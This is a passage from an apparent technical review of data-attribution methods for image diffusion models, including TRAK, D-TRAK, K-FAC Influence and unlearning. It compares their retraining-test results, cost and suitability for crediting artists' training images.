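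The reason K-FAC Influence does better is less clear. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the true noise as the target in EK-FAC, which brings the matrix closer to TRAK's, the LDS on CIFAR-2 fell only from 26.7 to 25.2. The order of averaging may matter more. In plain K-FAC with the true noise, forming the products before averaging gave an LDS of 17.6, while averaging a and b over timesteps and image positions first gave 6.2. TRAK also averages before it forms products, although it averages whole gradients. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the random projection.

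Their removal tests favour K-FAC Influence less clearly. Deleting 500 of the 5,000 CIFAR-2 images raised the loss on the generated picture by 0.0022 when the images were chosen at random, 0.0031 when they were chosen by TRAK, 0.0037 by D-TRAK and 0.0044 by K-FAC Influence, with standard errors of 0.0005 or 0.0006. With 100 images deleted, D-TRAK and K-FAC Influence were almost level, at 0.0029 and 0.0030. On CIFAR-10, the differences between these two methods were also well within the standard errors.

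K-FAC Influence takes more computation than TRAK. For CIFAR-10, estimating the curvature took 35 hours on one A100 GPU and computing the training gradients took another six, compared with about 15 hours for TRAK's training gradients. Unlike TRAK, the version that Mlodozeniec and colleagues timed needs another pass through the training set for each new batch of pictures, though storing compressed gradients would avoid this.

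### The loss as a stand-in for probability

These tests measure how well the scores predict the loss on a picture, but a copyright holder might ask whether deleting certain works would make the picture less likely. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested how well the scores predict changes in log-probability, using a version of CIFAR-2 with small random amounts added to the pixel values so that they could compute it. Using gradients of the simple loss, K-FAC Influence reached an LDS of 21.6 and TRAK 10.4. D-TRAK reached 14.9, and predictions from one retrained model reached 35.2. The scores therefore predict probability to some extent, and TRAK's predict it about as well as they predict the loss.

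As in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the evidence lower bound, which is the loss with timestep weights from probability theory, worked worse than the simple loss, although it is closer to the log-probability. When the methods differentiated the bound, the LDS fell to 10.1 for K-FAC Influence and 4.0 for TRAK. The simple loss worked better even for predicting the bound itself. On ordinary CIFAR-2, K-FAC Influence reached an LDS of 27.1 on this task with gradients of the simple loss and 13.6 with gradients of the bound.

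A test of single timesteps offers a partial explanation. Gradients of the loss at timestep 200 predicted changes in the loss at timestep 50 better than gradients at timestep 50 itself did (an LDS of 18.5 against 12.0). Gradients at timestep 50 predicted changes in the loss at timestep 200 with an LDS of only 3.1. The bound gives more weight to low timesteps, where the gradients seem to be least informative.

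When Mlodozeniec and colleagues deleted random halves of the training set, the loss on generated pictures nearly always rose, but K-FAC Influence predicted rises and falls about equally often. It also overestimated the size of the changes. Neither error lowers the LDS.

### Weights for parameters and credit for contributors

TRAK's score treats all parameters alike, although some layers may matter more for attribution than others. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* learns a weight for each group of parameters, which adjusts how much that group contributes to the score. It reports improvements for TracIn, TRAK, Journey TRAK, D-TRAK and DAS in tests on a CIFAR-2 diffusion model and fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion.

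Separate sets of weights can also focus the attribution on one aspect of an image, such as its subject, style or background. For a generated watercolour of the Pokémon Eevee in a bamboo forest, D-TRAK produced a different list of training images with the weights learned for each of these aspects. The training images were synthetic, so the researchers knew which ones had supplied each aspect.

Other work credits contributors instead of images. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average improvement in the result when a given contributor joins, taken over every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose a model scores 0 for quality with no data, 8 with the work of artist A or artist B alone, and 10 with both. Whoever joins first adds 8 and the other adds 2, so each has a Shapley value of 5. Leave-one-out would give each artist only 2, because their work overlaps,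 and would leave 6 of the 10 points unassigned. Shapley values always add up to the total, so they are well suited to dividing a payment.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the result for every subset of contributors, and ten contributors form 1,024 subsets. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, the study in which D-TRAK did poorly as a baseline, estimates these values with less retraining. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) attributes properties of text-to-image models to contributors without training new models. Both methods explain a property of the whole model, so they do not replace TRAK for tracing a single image.

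### Evidence from text-to-image models

The largest retraining test in this report that includes TRAK uses a text-to-image model trained on 100,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) compared TRAK, Journey TRAK and D-TRAK with several other approaches on 110 generated pictures.

One of these, attribution by unlearning, changes the model's parameters in a single Newton step that raises the loss on the generated image, then measures how much the loss on each training image rises. To first order, this rise is proportional to the product of the two images' loss gradients with an inverse curvature matrix between them, as in an influence function. However, unlearning measures the actual change in loss and does not compress gradients. Wang and colleagues improved it by replacing a diagonal curvature matrix with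 EK-FAC.

Unlearning is slow because every new picture requires running the changed model on the whole training set. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to reproduce unlearning's rankings from the ready-made features of the image encoder DINO and CLIP's text encoder. They trained it on about 5,000 generated pictures, each with rankings for 10,000 candidate training images. With this network, they can attribute a new picture by searching for training images with similar vectors.

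The table shows average results after deleting the 4,000 highest-scoring images and retraining. The rise in loss is in thousandths and the squared pixel difference is in hundredths.

| Method | Time per picture | Storage | Rise in loss | Pixel difference | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | – | – | 3.47 | 4.05 | 0.785 |
| TRAK | 3.8 minutes | 290 GB | 7.05 | 4.75 | 0.749 |
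| Journey TRAK | 3.6 minutes | 290 GB | 5.72 | 5.42 | 0.753 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 30 GB | 9.59 | 7.82 | 0.644 |
| Unlearning with EK-FAC | 2.3 hours | 1.9 GB | 10.70 | 7.54 | 0.580 |
| DINO similarity | 12 milliseconds | 0.35 GB | 8.06 | 5.88 | 0.627 |
| Trained features | 19 milliseconds | 0.35 GB | 9.35 | 6.27 | 0.605 |

TRAK does better than random deletion, but worse on all three measures than a search for images with similar DINO features. With only 500 images deleted, TRAK raised the loss more than DINO did (5.18 against 4.76), but the pictures changed less according to CLIP. D-TRAK does much better than TRAK and nearly as well as unlearning. However, TRAK and D-TRAK used different amounts of storage, which they would not with the same k, number of models and precision, so their settings evidently differed and the comparison between them is not exact.

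Speed matters if attribution is to accompany every generated picture. This model takes 21.5 seconds to generate a picture, and D-TRAK takes more than twice as long to attribute it. D-TRAK's stored gradients also take up more space than the training images, which total 19 gigabytes. Wang and colleagues note that image services charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, and that attribution could cost far more.

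Liu and colleagues combine K-FAC with gradients of the network's summed output, then train a fast model to predict the resulting rankings from the diffusion model's activations. In removal tests on CIFAR-10, ArtBench and MS COCO, the slow method did better than the best unlearning methods on two of the three datasets. The fast model kept most of the slow method's accuracy and used four to five orders of magnitude less computation per image.

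The evidence on Stable Diffusion is indirect. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the model, because that would take too much computation. They tested only whether their trained features reproduced unlearning's rankings of 100,000 candidates for each picture. The candidates came from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. Agreement with unlearning does not show that either method is right, and the features also reproduce unlearning's mistakes.

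In *Concept-TRAK*, Park and colleagues taught Stable Diffusion a new concept by fitting one artificial word to a few example images, with the model's parameters frozen, and then generated pictures using that word. A good attribution method should find those examples among 100,000 unrelated LAION images. In a trial on 48 pictures, TRAK with the simple loss placed only 4 per cent of the examples in its top ten. Changing both losses to target the concept raised this to 34 per cent, removing the randomness from the noisy images raised it to 56 per cent, and scaling the gradient at every timestep to the same length raised it to 96 per cent.

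The last step made the largest difference, although similar rescaling had barely changed the LDS in earlier experiments on CIFAR-2. In this test the method has to find a handful of images behind one concept, whereas the LDS adds up scores over thousands of images.

Park and colleagues also trained a small model on coloured shapes with no red triangles, then had it generate some. The top ten training images from D-TRAK and DAS were always triangles and never red, while TRAK's were triangles 60 per cent of the time and red 30 per cent. A single ranking per picture could hardly do well on both colour and shape, because no training image was a red triangle. Concept-TRAK, which ranks images separately for each concept, scored 80 and 90 per cent. On photographs of faces, TRAK beat D-TRAK by 84 per cent to 50 when the training set contained the relevant combination of features, the reverse of their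 usual order on the LDS. But this test measures whether the retrieved images show the same feature, which is a form of resemblance, so a method could pass it without finding the images that influenced the model.

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* scores training images without using the model. It compares small patches of the generated image with patches of the training images, using a formula for what an ideal denoiser would do. This helps when the model is private but the training data are available. Two models that produced the same image from the same data would get the same scores, so the scores cannot show how a particular model's training affected the result.

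### What the tests leave open

On MS COCO, the ranking of methods can depend on the measure. Deleting the training images selected by TRAK raised the loss more than deleting those selected by Journey TRAK, but the latter changed the pixels more. Unlearning did better than D-TRAK on the loss and CLIP similarity, but slightly worse on pixels. An LDS based on the loss is therefore not enough to determine which method best explains the picture.

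Another limitation is that most of the retraining tests use only 5,000 to 100,000 images, or small adapters added to Stable Diffusion. The effect of any one image shrinks as the training set grows, so a method that works on CIFAR-2 might have very little to detect in a model trained on hundreds of millions of images.

The low LDS values are a serious problem for paying artists. A correlation of 0.10 to 0.27 for whole subsets gives little indication of how reliable one image's score or one artist's total is. Seed noise accounts for part of the shortfall, but that does not help an artist whose payment depends on a particular score. Payments also depend on the size of an effect, which the LDS does not measure and K-FAC Influence overestimated. The trained features of Wang and colleagues reproduce only the ranking, so they cannot show how much more the top image mattered than the next. Mlodozeniec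 and colleagues conclude that uses requiring accurate numbers, such as copyright cases, need better stand-ins for probability and more accurate influence functions.
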